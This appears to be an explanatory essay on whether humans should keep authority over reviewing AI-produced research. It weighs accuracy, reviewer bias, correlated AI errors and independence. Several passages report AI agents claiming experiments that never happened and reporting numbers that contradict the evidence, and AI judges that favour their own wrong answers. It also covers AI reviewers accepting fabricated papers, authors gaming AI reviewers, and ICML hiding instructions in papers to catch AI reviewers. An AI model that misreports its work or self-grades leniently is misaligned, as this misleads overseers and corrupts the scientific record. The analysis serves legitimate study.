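# Why humans should, or need not, review the knowledge that AI produces

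## What human review of AI-generated knowledge means, and why it is disputed

AI systems now write research papers, prove theorems and review manuscripts faster than people can examine the results. AI-generated knowledge covers the claims, proofs, analyses and reviews that an AI system mainly produced and that someone offers as true. Human review means that a person examines such a result and has the authority to accept it, reject it or return it for more work. Researchers, journal editors and philosophers disagree about whether people should keep that authority when other AI systems could do much of the checking.

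Suppose an AI system delivers 1,000 findings to a research field, and 100 of them are false. Researchers might know the number from the system's record on earlier batches, but they don't know which findings are false. Accepting the whole batch would mean building on 100 errors, and rejecting it would mean losing 900 true results. So somebody has to decide which findings enter the record that other researchers, doctors and engineers rely on. Should people or a second AI system decide, and why should it matter which if both would sort the batch equally well?

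AI systems already produce research, but its quality is very uneven. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews the paper. One of its three submissions to a 2025 workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold; the workshop accepted about 70% of papers. In mathematics, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that, according to OpenAI, resolve or make substantial progress on long-standing open problems. Results in open-ended science are much worse. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to existing work. None met all the conditions set by scientists, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that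 never happened or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

People cannot read all of this output, a problem that *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes as a shortage of collective attention. AI may not readily solve it, since *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that current AI finds only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. Yet King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The two results are compatible, because an AI review can be better than a human one and still miss most of a paper's errors.

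King, the political scientist who led that comparison, doubts that quality settles the matter. In Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, he asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave presents a critical reading in which the prompts given to an AI reviewer lock in whatever views dominated the discipline when AI arrived. The question of who chose the standard remains even if a reviewer applies it perfectly.

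### Four acts under one name

The word "review" covers four separate acts, which could be divided among different people or between people and machines. One finding from the batch, for example, is that a common blood-pressure drug slows a form of kidney disease.

Verifying the finding means using a method the field accepts to check that it is correct. A second team might rerun the analysis or repeat the trial, or a program might check a theorem's formal proof line by line. These checks do not guarantee that the finding is true. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that replication shows that a result is robust, and that formal verification shows only that the formalized statement follows, given the formalization and a trusted checker.

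Judging the finding's importance is a separate task, which involves deciding whether it deserves a larger trial, publication or funding. Two specialists can agree that the drug works and still disagree about its importance, because one cares more about a rarer and more severe disease. Someone also has to interpret the finding by judging whether the drug protects the kidney directly or only by lowering blood pressure, and whether doctors should change what they prescribe. Evaluation, the wider judgment of a claim, covers its importance, its meaning and whether the evidence for it is sufficient.

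Certifying a finding means vouching for it so that others can rely on it without repeating the check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations in 88 hours. According to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* (2026), the body that offers a prize for the solution replied that the problem was apparently solved but that its own review would take time. OpenAI could not certify the solution on that body's behalf, whatever checks it had done itself. Certification need not favour human authors, though, and *Rethinking Publication* (2026) proposes a framework that certifies valid work whatever its origin.

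An argument for keeping people in one of these acts need not apply to the others. If importance depends on what people care about, that is a reason for people to choose which of the 1,000 findings to pursue, but not for them to check the references by hand. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) makes roughly this division. It proposes that software can take over verification, while a human expert judges significance and equity, because judgment has to be open to challenge and someone has to account for it. Heidari and Mohseni divide peer review in a similar way. They would let AI check statistics, code and references, and even replicate studies, but want a human reviewer, whose name the editor knows, to understand the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation.

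The *Into the Unknown* experiment shows such a division and one of its weaknesses. Ten scientists proposed the research directions and said what a successful paper would have to establish. An AI system drafted the detailed checklists, the scientists made 112 edits, and an automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, then applied the checklists to all 135 papers. But GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems under examination, and it had the best result on integrity, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. Lee and colleagues analyse the judge's reliability, but a judge that had not written any of the papers would provide a more independent check.

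### Testimony, understanding and answerability

Arguments about review use three further ideas that are easy to confuse. Testimony means accepting a claim because a source says so, without grasping the reasons for it. A traveller who believes that her train leaves from platform 4 because the clerk told her so is relying on testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers regard it as an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to know as much as people usually think they know. Epistemic dependence means relying on others for beliefs whose grounds one cannot check, as every working scientist does.

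Understanding something means grasping why it is so. An electrician who understands why a fuse blows when the heater and the kettle run together can explain it to the resident, defend that explanation against a rival one, and predict what will happen in the house next door. A resident who only remembers "not both at once" has a true and useful belief, but he cannot use it to work out whether a different heater would also blow the fuse.

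A person is answerable when others can ask them for reasons, hold them to those reasons and make them bear the consequences. An engineer who signs off a bridge is answerable because the client can demand her calculations, and her profession can take away her licence if they were careless. Being answerable does not guarantee understanding, since an engineer can sign off a design she has not followed, and a reviewer can approve an AI system's proof without following it.

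Whether an AI system can give testimony is disputed. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that testimony ordinarily needs a speaker who takes responsibility for the claim, and that a language model inherits the traces of human testimony without the standing to do so. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI output as testimony in everyday practice. When an AI system reports that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, they check the date or trust it depending on the subject, just as they would with a human informant. Both papers can be right, because people can treat the output as testimony even though the system cannot be held responsible for it in the way a colleague can.

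### Whether unaccepted output is knowledge

On the usual philosophical view, knowledge needs a knower, someone who believes the claim on good grounds. If one of the 900 true findings sits unread on a server, whether it is knowledge therefore depends on whether an AI system can be a knower. The answer may also depend on whether a teller must know something for the hearer to come to know it, an unsettled question raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. If the teller must know it, and AI systems know nothing, then nobody gains knowledge simply by taking an AI system's word.

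Recent proposals differ on when AI output counts as knowledge. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) holds that output becomes a user's own effective cognition only after the user has audited the evidence and tested it in practice. *Rethinking Publication* accepts a machine-made result as valid knowledge as it stands. *The Verification Bottleneck* suggests an intermediate status, provisional knowledge, with explicit conditions for raising or lowering a claim's status.

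The dispute over review depends little on how "knowledge" is defined. If knowledge requires human acceptance, that still leaves open how carefully a person must examine a finding before accepting it. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 findings in one morning has accepted them, but has not protected the field from the false ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment would have shown it to be wrong, can lead to this kind of approval. If the 900 true findings instead count as knowledge while still on the server, that is no reason to admit them unread, because nobody can tell them from the 100 false ones. Under either definition, supporters of human review have to explain what it achieves or respects, and opponents have to explain why a machine would do as well.

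### Reasons that would survive better machines

The verbs "achieve" and "respect" reflect the distinction that matters most for the argument, between instrumental and non-instrumental grounds for human review. An instrumental ground holds only while review improves results or prevents harm, just as a swimming pool needs a lifeguard only until some device prevents drowning better. A non-instrumental ground would hold even if AI judged more accurately. For example, a defendant keeps her right to speak at her trial even if the judge can predict every word she will say.

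A non-instrumental reason can still be outweighed by a competing one. Heidari and Mohseni, who defend human-led science partly on such reasons, concede that speed may come first in an extreme emergency. Instrumental and non-instrumental reasons differ in which facts could weaken them. A new benchmark score can weaken an instrumental reason but not a non-instrumental one, though it may increase what people give up by acting on the non-instrumental one.

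Heidari and Mohseni separate the two by granting, for argument's sake, that AI does the central work of science better than human researchers do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less wasted effort. This strong assumption concerns only competence. The AI system might still not pursue human ends, and it could still err, so a batch of 1,000 findings could contain false ones. The assumption also gives no one a way to confirm that it holds.

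They also imagine an extreme case, an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People would have nothing left to verify, but they would still have to decide which questions to ask and what the answers meant for them. If the oracle were withdrawn, they would have no way to carry on.

The strong assumption is useful because it shows which arguments would stop applying as models improve. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues from experiments that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews, a conclusion that needs to be retested with each new generation. Mathematics shows how quickly the situation can change. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said of ten research-level problems that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. By October, the company was releasing many of its new results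 with proofs that a computer can check. Those results had less need for an expert to confirm each step, but they still needed someone to explain the proofs.

An argument may be decisive now even if it would later stop applying. The 114 papers that failed the integrity check are a good reason for humans to review AI-written research closely in 2026, whatever happens by 2030, but it would be a mistake to base a permanent rule on them.

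### The positions

Supporters of automated review argue that AI evaluators can check far more claims than people can, faster and perhaps more accurately. They conclude that requiring human review delays true findings and may let more false ones through.

There are five arguments for human review. The first is that people can provide an independent check, since AI systems may share errors that none of them can detect, and people who reason differently might catch them. The second is that people need to understand their findings, because a community that cannot explain them cannot defend, correct or build on them for itself. The third is that someone must take responsibility for a claim when others act on it. Heidari and Mohseni observe that current AI systems cannot be sanctioned as members of a profession are and stake no reputation on what they produce. The fourth is that people are capable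 of judging for themselves, and a practice in which they only receive conclusions fails to respect their dignity. The fifth is that collective self-determination requires the members of a society to decide together which questions to pursue and what the answers mean for the way they live.

The independent check is a purely instrumental ground for human review, and it applies mostly to verification. Dignity and self-determination are the clearest non-instrumental grounds, and self-determination has far more to do with importance and meaning than with whether a proof is correct. Understanding and responsibility are each both instrumental and non-instrumental grounds, so two people can defend human review in the same words but disagree once the machines improve.

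## The case for automating evaluation

All five grounds for human review face the same rival proposal, that AI systems should do the evaluating because people can no longer do it in time and have never done it very well. The strongest version rests on four claims: AI can keep up with the volume of research, it only has to do better than the reviewers science has now, engineers can find and correct its biases, and slow review leads to deaths. But few of the researchers who supply the evidence for this proposal want AI to decide alone. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe the failings of human reviewers at length but still want a person to take full responsibility for every review.

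### More papers than reviewers

The pressure is greatest at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three conferences where AI researchers publish much of their work. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,051 submissions to the three in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025, and estimates 73,883 for 2026. The estimate combines actual counts for ICLR and ICML with a NeurIPS figure that assumes the previous year's growth continued. Later totals may be much higher. In a personal post, Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to the next ICLR alone at 60,000 and relays another researcher's claim that this exceeds all the conference's earlier years combined, though neither claim is confirmed.

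Submissions are growing in other fields too. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to the public repository arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase, while Jayaram and colleagues say they cannot definitively attribute the growth at the conferences to AI.

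The supply of reviewers has not kept up with demand. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people to assess that year's workshop proposals and recruited 353. At five journals that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, the share of invited reviewers who agreed fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. They also report that about 10% of reviewers write around half of all reviews, and that reviewing took well over 100 million hours worldwide in 2020. Checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days.

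Even a modest rise in submissions can greatly lengthen the wait for a decision. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper in the journal Management Science, models a journal as a queue in which the average time to a decision is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of papers the journal can process in a month and λ is the number that arrive. A small journal that can process 10 papers a month and receives 8 would have an average wait of half a month. Submissions to Management Science rose by 22% between 2024 and 2025, and the same rise at the small journal would bring arrivals to 9.76 a month and the average wait to just over four months. Editors can shorten the queue by asking reviewers to spend less time on each paper, but this makes decisions less accurate.

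There are alternatives to automation. From October 2026, arXiv limits how many papers each person may submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Heidari and Mohseni accept that preserving human review will require such limits. Hiemstra calls AI reviewing "completely insane" and suggests that conferences invite their speakers instead.

Supporters of automation can reply that limits on submissions leave good work unread. Suppose a batch of 1,000 findings includes 900 true ones, and reviewers have time to examine only 200. If they choose at random, about 720 true findings will go unexamined. A limit on submissions would probably do better than random choice, since authors would submit their best work, but some true findings would still be missed. The growth in submissions forces a choice between rationing research, checking it by machine and letting much of it through unchecked,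 but it isn't evidence that machines would check it well.

### Comparing AI with actual reviewers

AI reviewers invent references, miss errors and favour well-known institutions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that these failings count against AI only if actual human reviewers, rather than a "romanticized ideal", do better. They present evidence that human reviewers perform poorly.

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues tested reviewers by planting eight weaknesses of design or analysis in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. Later studies gave similar results. Training reviewers produced only small gains, which did not last past a six-month follow-up.

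These figures are for single reviewers, but journals usually ask several. If three reviewers each had a one-in-four chance of noticing any given flaw, independently of the others, together they would find about 58% of the flaws and miss about 42%. They would miss more if some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. Bornmann and colleagues (2010) found a mean agreement of about 0.17 on a statistic called kappa, which measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

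κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. If each reviewer recommends half of all papers, they would agree on 50 papers out of 100 by chance. With a kappa of 0.17, they would agree on 58 or 59.

Whole committees do somewhat better. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and Jayaram and colleagues report that the two disagreed on 23% of them. Since the conference accepted 22.7% of papers, committees that chose at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Among papers that weren't borderline, the committees disagreed on 16%.

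Reviewers can agree that a result is correct and still disagree about its importance, so disagreement doesn't always mean that a reviewer has made a mistake. Low agreement is therefore stronger evidence against human verification, where there is a right answer, than against human judgments of importance. Low agreement is still hard on authors, because whether a paper is accepted can depend on which committee reads it.

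There is also evidence that reviewers are biased, which is harder to excuse. Tomkins and colleagues (2017) found that when reviewers for a computer science conference could see who had written each paper, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for famous authors, 1.58 times as high for authors from prestigious universities and 2.10 times as high for authors from prestigious companies. An odds ratio of 2.10 would turn an even chance into about 68%. In an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), readers gave the same scientific content lower marks when the English sounded less like a native speaker's.

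AI also writes some of the reviews that are presented as human. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at one 2025 conference were probably AI-generated. ICML bans authors from using AI when they review other submissions, and its organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI system include telltale phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of authors this way and rejected their papers. A conference that bans AI evaluation may therefore still receive AI reviews, without being able to identify or test them.

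AI should be judged with the same realism, and its results change quickly. *The Verification Bottleneck* puts the share of errors that current AI finds at 21%. Jayaram and colleagues tested newer systems on 29 verified errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single pass, and Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into sections and examines each in depth, found 89.7%. The best system in the original test had scored 21.1%, but part of the gain reflects more lenient marking. The test is also small and covers the kind of error with the clearest right answer. Its results can't be compared directly with those of Godlee's experiment, which used different papers and flaws.

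### Missed errors and false alarms

If an AI system caught 90% of the 100 false findings in the batch of 1,000 and a human reviewer caught 30%, the AI system would let 10 through and the human would let 70 through. At these rates, which are invented for illustration, insisting on the human reviewer would put 60 more errors into the scientific record.

But an evaluator can also reject true findings. Suppose the evaluator that catches 90% of false findings is strict and also rejects 20% of true ones, while the other is lenient and rejects only 2%.

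| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| False findings accepted | 10 | 70 |
| True findings rejected | 180 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 190 | 88 |
| Share of accepted findings that are false | 1.4% | 7.4% |

The lenient evaluator now makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the strict one, although it misses most of the false findings. The strict evaluator accepts 60 fewer false findings but rejects 162 more true ones, so it is better only if accepting a false finding is more than 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a true one. That may well be the case for claims about a heart drug, which doctors will act on, but it may not be for early ideas in a field where other researchers will test everything again.

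False alarms are a practical problem for AI reviewers. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises 10 possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After 10 runs, a person would have to check about 100 possible problems to find one critical error. The Paper Assistant Tool is designed to avoid this by coordinating its separate checks and searching the web to check that references exist. Authors at two conferences were offered the tool, and over 90% of those who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful. Yet only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said that it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. An author can ignore a mistaken comment on a draft, but if an automated evaluator could reject papers, some findings would be lost because of such mistakes.

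### Testing and correcting an evaluator

An AI evaluator can make systematic errors, but supporters argue that these are easier to find and fix. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that researchers can give an AI system the same manuscript thousands of times, changing only the author's name, sex or university. The repetitions average out random variation, so any remaining difference in scores must come from the changed detail. Researchers can't test a human reviewer this way, because she would remember the paper. Tomkins and colleagues needed a whole conference to measure the biases of its reviewers as a group.

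Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) have already run such tests on AI. In nearly 9,000 evaluations of economics submissions, the models favoured prominent institutions, men and renowned economists, even after controlling for quality. Critics can cite this as evidence that AI reviewers are biased, but supporters can reply that anyone can detect and measure the bias. Developers can then retrain the model, combine several models or hide the authors' names. A successful correction applies to every later review, whereas training human reviewers brought small benefits that faded within months.

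The argument works best for biases that have a clear test. Everyone can agree that changing the name on a paper should not change its score. But AI reviewers may also undervalue highly original work, and no simple substitution will reveal that, because experts often disagree at first about which original work is good. Human reviewers have the same weakness, so the problem does not by itself favor human review. But it means engineers can correct an evaluator only where someone can already say what a correct evaluation would be.

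Training can also reintroduce human faults. OpenReviewer, which was trained on 79,000 expert reviews from machine learning conferences, matches human recommendations more than twice as often as the best general model in the comparison. That is an improvement if the human recommendations were sound, but if they favoured famous authors, a system that predicts them well may learn to do the same. Its bias would then affect every journal that used it, whereas a single reviewer's faults affect only the papers she reads. Correction is therefore more valuable and more urgent with AI, and the advantage exists only if the system's owner lets outsiders test it and acts on the results.

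### The cost of delay

The strongest moral argument for automating evaluation is that human review can delay results that people urgently need. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and an AI system finds a cure. If human review delays the cure by six months, about 5,000 more people die. Defenders of human review would have to justify the delay to the families of those who died.

Publishing delays are long. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review in which the median time from submission to publication for biomedical papers ranged from 70 to 558 days. But peer review is only part of the time it takes to bring a drug to patients, and researchers can often share results before a journal publishes them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also note that AI has sped up particular tasks, such as finding reviewers, but that nobody has yet tested whether it shortens the total time to publication.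 The number of lives at stake in any real case is therefore much less certain than the example suggests.

Heidari and Mohseni's main reply is that people may use a treatment before anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without one. If clinical trials show that an AI-discovered treatment works, doctors can prescribe it while researchers investigate why. The scientific record would describe the treatment as verified but not yet understood, and explaining it would become a priority.

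This reply answers the charge that waiting for understanding leads to deaths, but it is less effective against the complaint that verification is slow. Doctors adopted anaesthesia and lithium because evidence showed that they worked, and somebody still has to judge the evidence for a new treatment. If an AI system could judge the trial results as reliably in an hour as a committee could in six months, the committee would still delay the cure. The division of peer review that Heidari and Mohseni propose would reduce this problem, but their named human reviewer could still delay publication.

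Their other replies are about the risks of moving quickly. A society that relies on treatments nobody understands is less able to anticipate, challenge or correct their harmful effects. In the extreme, they argue, human survival depends on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on. These arguments are reasons to accept some delay, but they don't establish how much, because a remote danger to civilisation is hard to weigh against a known number of deaths this year.

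Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies do not remove the tradeoff, because money and time that researchers spend on understanding a treatment that already works cannot go to finding the next one. Human direction of research also has drawbacks, since people can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. Heidari and Mohseni think the value of understanding and self-government justifies accepting all this. Supporters of automation can agree that those things are valuable and still think the losses too great, particularly when they harm patients who had no part in the decision.

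### From accuracy to authority

All four arguments depend on the moral premise that whoever judges most accurately at the least cost should be the one to judge. This seems to follow from caring about truth, since anyone who wants true findings in the record and false ones kept out has a reason to prefer the evaluator that sorts them best, whether human or machine. Preferring a worse evaluator because it is human looks like caring more about something other than truth.

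Caring about truth is not enough to support the premise, however. The strict and lenient evaluators both serve the truth, one by keeping out falsehoods and the other by letting in more true findings. Someone has to decide how much each matters before anyone can say which evaluator is more accurate in the relevant sense. The words "at the least cost" also add a value other than truth. If an AI evaluator were slightly less accurate than a human panel but a thousand times cheaper, someone who cared only about truth would choose the panel, and the case for the AI would have to rest on what else the money could buy.

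Believing a judgment is also different from giving it authority. A cricket club should believe the best weather forecaster in the country when she says it will rain on Saturday, but that doesn't mean she should decide whether to cancel the match. The club also has to consider the players' travel, the visitors' wishes and how much a wet pitch matters to them. Similarly, an AI system's accuracy gives people a strong reason to believe it when it says a finding is correct, but whether the finding deserves more funding or should change medical practice depends partly on what people want.

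The premise is much harder to reject when evaluation is only verification. Whether a proof contains a mistake does not depend on anyone's wishes, and missing the mistake is no better because the reviewer is human. Suppose an AI system would let through 60 fewer false findings than human reviewers and reject no more true ones. Anyone who still wants humans to make the final check has to name a benefit other than accuracy that outweighs the 60 additional errors.

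## Human review as an independent check

An AI evaluator can be more accurate than every human reviewer and still miss errors that a human would catch. The case for human review as an independent check is therefore about the accuracy of the whole process, not of each judge alone. Two judges who each miss 10% of false findings would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they both missed the same ones.

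### Why similar systems cannot vouch for each other

Heidari and Mohseni argue that an AI system's good record in one field does not guarantee that it will do well in a new one, so anyone who wants to rely on it there has to confirm that it is reliable there. Using a similar system to confirm this would be circular, because any doubt about how the first system handles the new field also applies to the second. Part of the check therefore has to come from outside the systems being tested. They conclude that, until someone has independently confirmed AI's reliability, this check needs people who understand the work.

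Suppose an AI system with a good record on adult drug trials starts to produce findings about newborns. If it wrongly assumes that a newborn's kidneys clear a drug as fast as an adult's, an evaluator trained on the same literature may make the same assumption and approve the error, so its approval is not an independent check.

The case for human review requires only that confirmation not rest wholly on the AI systems being tested. Human review is itself open to the charge of circularity, because reviewers learned from other humans, often from the same textbooks, and nobody has confirmed human judgment from a standpoint outside it. But every check shares some assumptions with the thing it checks. Two fallible judges with different training can still each expose some of the other's mistakes, and they expose more when their errors overlap less.

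### How a weaker judge can add more

Suppose the AI generator and the AI evaluator share a blind spot that contains 40 of the 100 false findings in the batch of 1,000. The evaluator misses all 40. It catches 90% of the other 60 and misses 6, so 46 false findings pass.

A journal that can add one more check could run a second copy of the evaluator, which would share the first copy's blind spot but make independent mistakes outside it. Or it could ask a human reviewer who catches only 30% of false findings, but at the same rate inside and outside the blind spot.

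| Second check | Blind-spot errors left | Other errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Another copy of the evaluator | 40 | 0.6 | 40.6 |
| Human reviewer | 28 | 4.2 | 32.2 |

Working alone, the human would let through 70 false findings and the evaluator 46, so she is the weaker judge. She still adds more because her errors are independent of the evaluator's.

More copies would not close the gap. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models repeated checking by giving each error its own chance, α, of passing a check, where a simpler model would give the evaluator a single error rate. An error then survives k checks with probability α^k. In the batch, the 60 ordinary errors have an α of 0.1 and the 40 in the blind spot have an α of 1, so the number of false findings left after k checks is:

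40 + 60 × 0.1^k

This never falls below 40, however many copies the journal runs.

The human's advantage depends on assumptions about how many false findings lie in the blind spot and how many of those she catches. The second copy would add more than she does if fewer than 17 of the 100 false findings lay in the blind spot, or if she caught 30% of ordinary errors but less than 9% of those in the blind spot.

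An independent check is also of little use if the reviewer lacks skill. A coin toss is independent of every AI system, and rejecting findings by coin toss would cut the 46 errors to about 23, but it would also discard about 450 of the 900 true findings. If the human reviewer wrongly rejected 2% of true findings, she would lose up to 18 of them while removing about 14 false ones. Her check would then be useful only if accepting a false finding were at least 1.3 times as bad as losing a true one.

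### How far AI systems share their errors

Tests with known answers suggest that AI models can share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

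A majority vote among AI models does not correct the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

AI evaluators are also lenient towards their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions without being told which model had written each one. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for its general leniency.

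AI reviewers of research papers also repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, and paired each criticism with those from other reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms were the same in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two humans, and 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI reviewer. Agreement isn't a fault when the flaw is real, and the AI reviewers may have agreed partly because they could list only five criticisms each and all chose the most serious problems. The figures show that a person would bring different criticisms to a panel of AI reviewers, but not that she would catch the errors they miss.

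*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that human reviewers' biases vary and partly cancel out, whereas AI systems trained on similar data are likely to share theirs. So although some of the disagreement between human reviewers is noise, some of it comes from the differences that make a second human opinion useful.

People's errors are not fully independent of AI systems' errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found a positive correlation between the prediction errors of people and language models. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. AI systems' errors may be much more strongly correlated with each other, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older AI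 models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Byun and Wilder also work out when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI system's predictions without knowing how good they are:

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the greatest plausible overlap between the two sets of errors, δ is the weakest plausible link between the AI's predictions and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. If the errors don't overlap, any link between the AI's predictions and the truth is enough to ensure that combining the two estimates helps. As the overlap grows, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, before the combination is sure to help. Combining them is therefore not guaranteed to improve the result in a new field, where nobody yet knows how good the AI is. The least certain number in the batch calculation is the human's 30% catch rate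 inside the blind spot, because she may share some of the mistaken assumptions that created that blind spot.

### AI authors and AI reviewers adapting to each other

The blind spot can also grow because authors and their AI tools learn what AI reviewers reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey 230 sources on this process in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly revised the presentation of papers in response to an AI reviewer's feedback, without changing the scientific evidence. Across three AI reviewers, the revisions succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) follows a single paper through this kind of revision. The AI reviewer first listed six weaknesses, then dropped three and softened the other three, although the paper's data, methods and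 results had not changed.

Even rewording a paper's abstract can raise the rating it gets from AI reviewers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested this on 100 papers, with eight AI reviews of each version. The average rating rose for more than 60% of the papers, though about half would rise by chance. The rise was statistically significant for about 38% of the papers, compared with only about 5% expected by chance.

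A clearer paper sometimes deserves a higher score, but an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych (2026), reported by Wang and colleagues, suggests that AI reviewers respond to presentation more readily than to soundness. Dycke and Gurevych altered 133 accepted papers. Some edits broke a link between the evidence and the conclusions, while others made only surface changes. The AI reviewers' scores for the two kinds of edit did not differ significantly.

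AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated research. For *BadScientist* (2025), AI agents wrote papers without running any real experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers noticed signs of misconduct and still recommended acceptance, and attempts to detect the fabrications did barely better than chance. The reviewers were models available in 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the tools for writing papers have improved as well.

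Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such adaptation could sustain itself. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to win acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick signs of quality. If y is the share of reviews that rely on quick signs, an author's advantage from acceptance-oriented work is:

α + βy

With invented values of −2 for α and 5 for β, authors benefit from acceptance-oriented work once more than 40% of reviews rely on quick signs. Reviewers face a similar threshold, because many such papers increase their workload and make shortcuts more tempting. Once both groups have passed their thresholds, each has more reason to continue because of what the other is doing, and a conference can keep publishing while the scientific value of its papers falls.

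Liu and colleagues present this mechanism as a warning rather than a forecast, and Wang and colleagues find only limited evidence that manipulation has changed real acceptance decisions. But if rewriting moved 30 of the batch's 60 ordinary errors into the blind spot, the evaluator would let through 73 false findings instead of 46. Polished writing can mislead people too, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that a trick that works on one human reviewer may not work on others, whereas the same rewriting strategy raised scores from several AI models.

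### Delegating everything except the evaluation

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that people can safely let AI generate ideas, search the literature and write drafts because they keep evaluating what it returns. They need not check everything, since that would redo the work AI was meant to save them, but they should look more closely at claims that are less likely to be reliable. Kubsch doubts that a more trustworthy AI would remove the need for checking, because a safe classroom tool does not protect students who use other tools elsewhere.

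Kubsch writes mainly about education, and he acknowledges that the disposition he describes is untested where AI is confidently wrong. For a research field, the batch calculation supports the slightly different claim that if researchers delegate both generation and evaluation to similar systems, nothing stops the 40 errors in the blind spot. They could safely delegate both if the evaluator, human or not, were independent enough of the generator.

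### Independence without people

The most obvious substitute for the human reviewer is an AI system built differently from the first evaluator. Suppose it catches 90% of the ordinary errors and half of those in the first evaluator's blind spot. As the second check, it would leave 20.6 false findings, compared with 32.2 for the human. It would still leave fewer than the human as long as it caught more than 21% of the errors in the blind spot.

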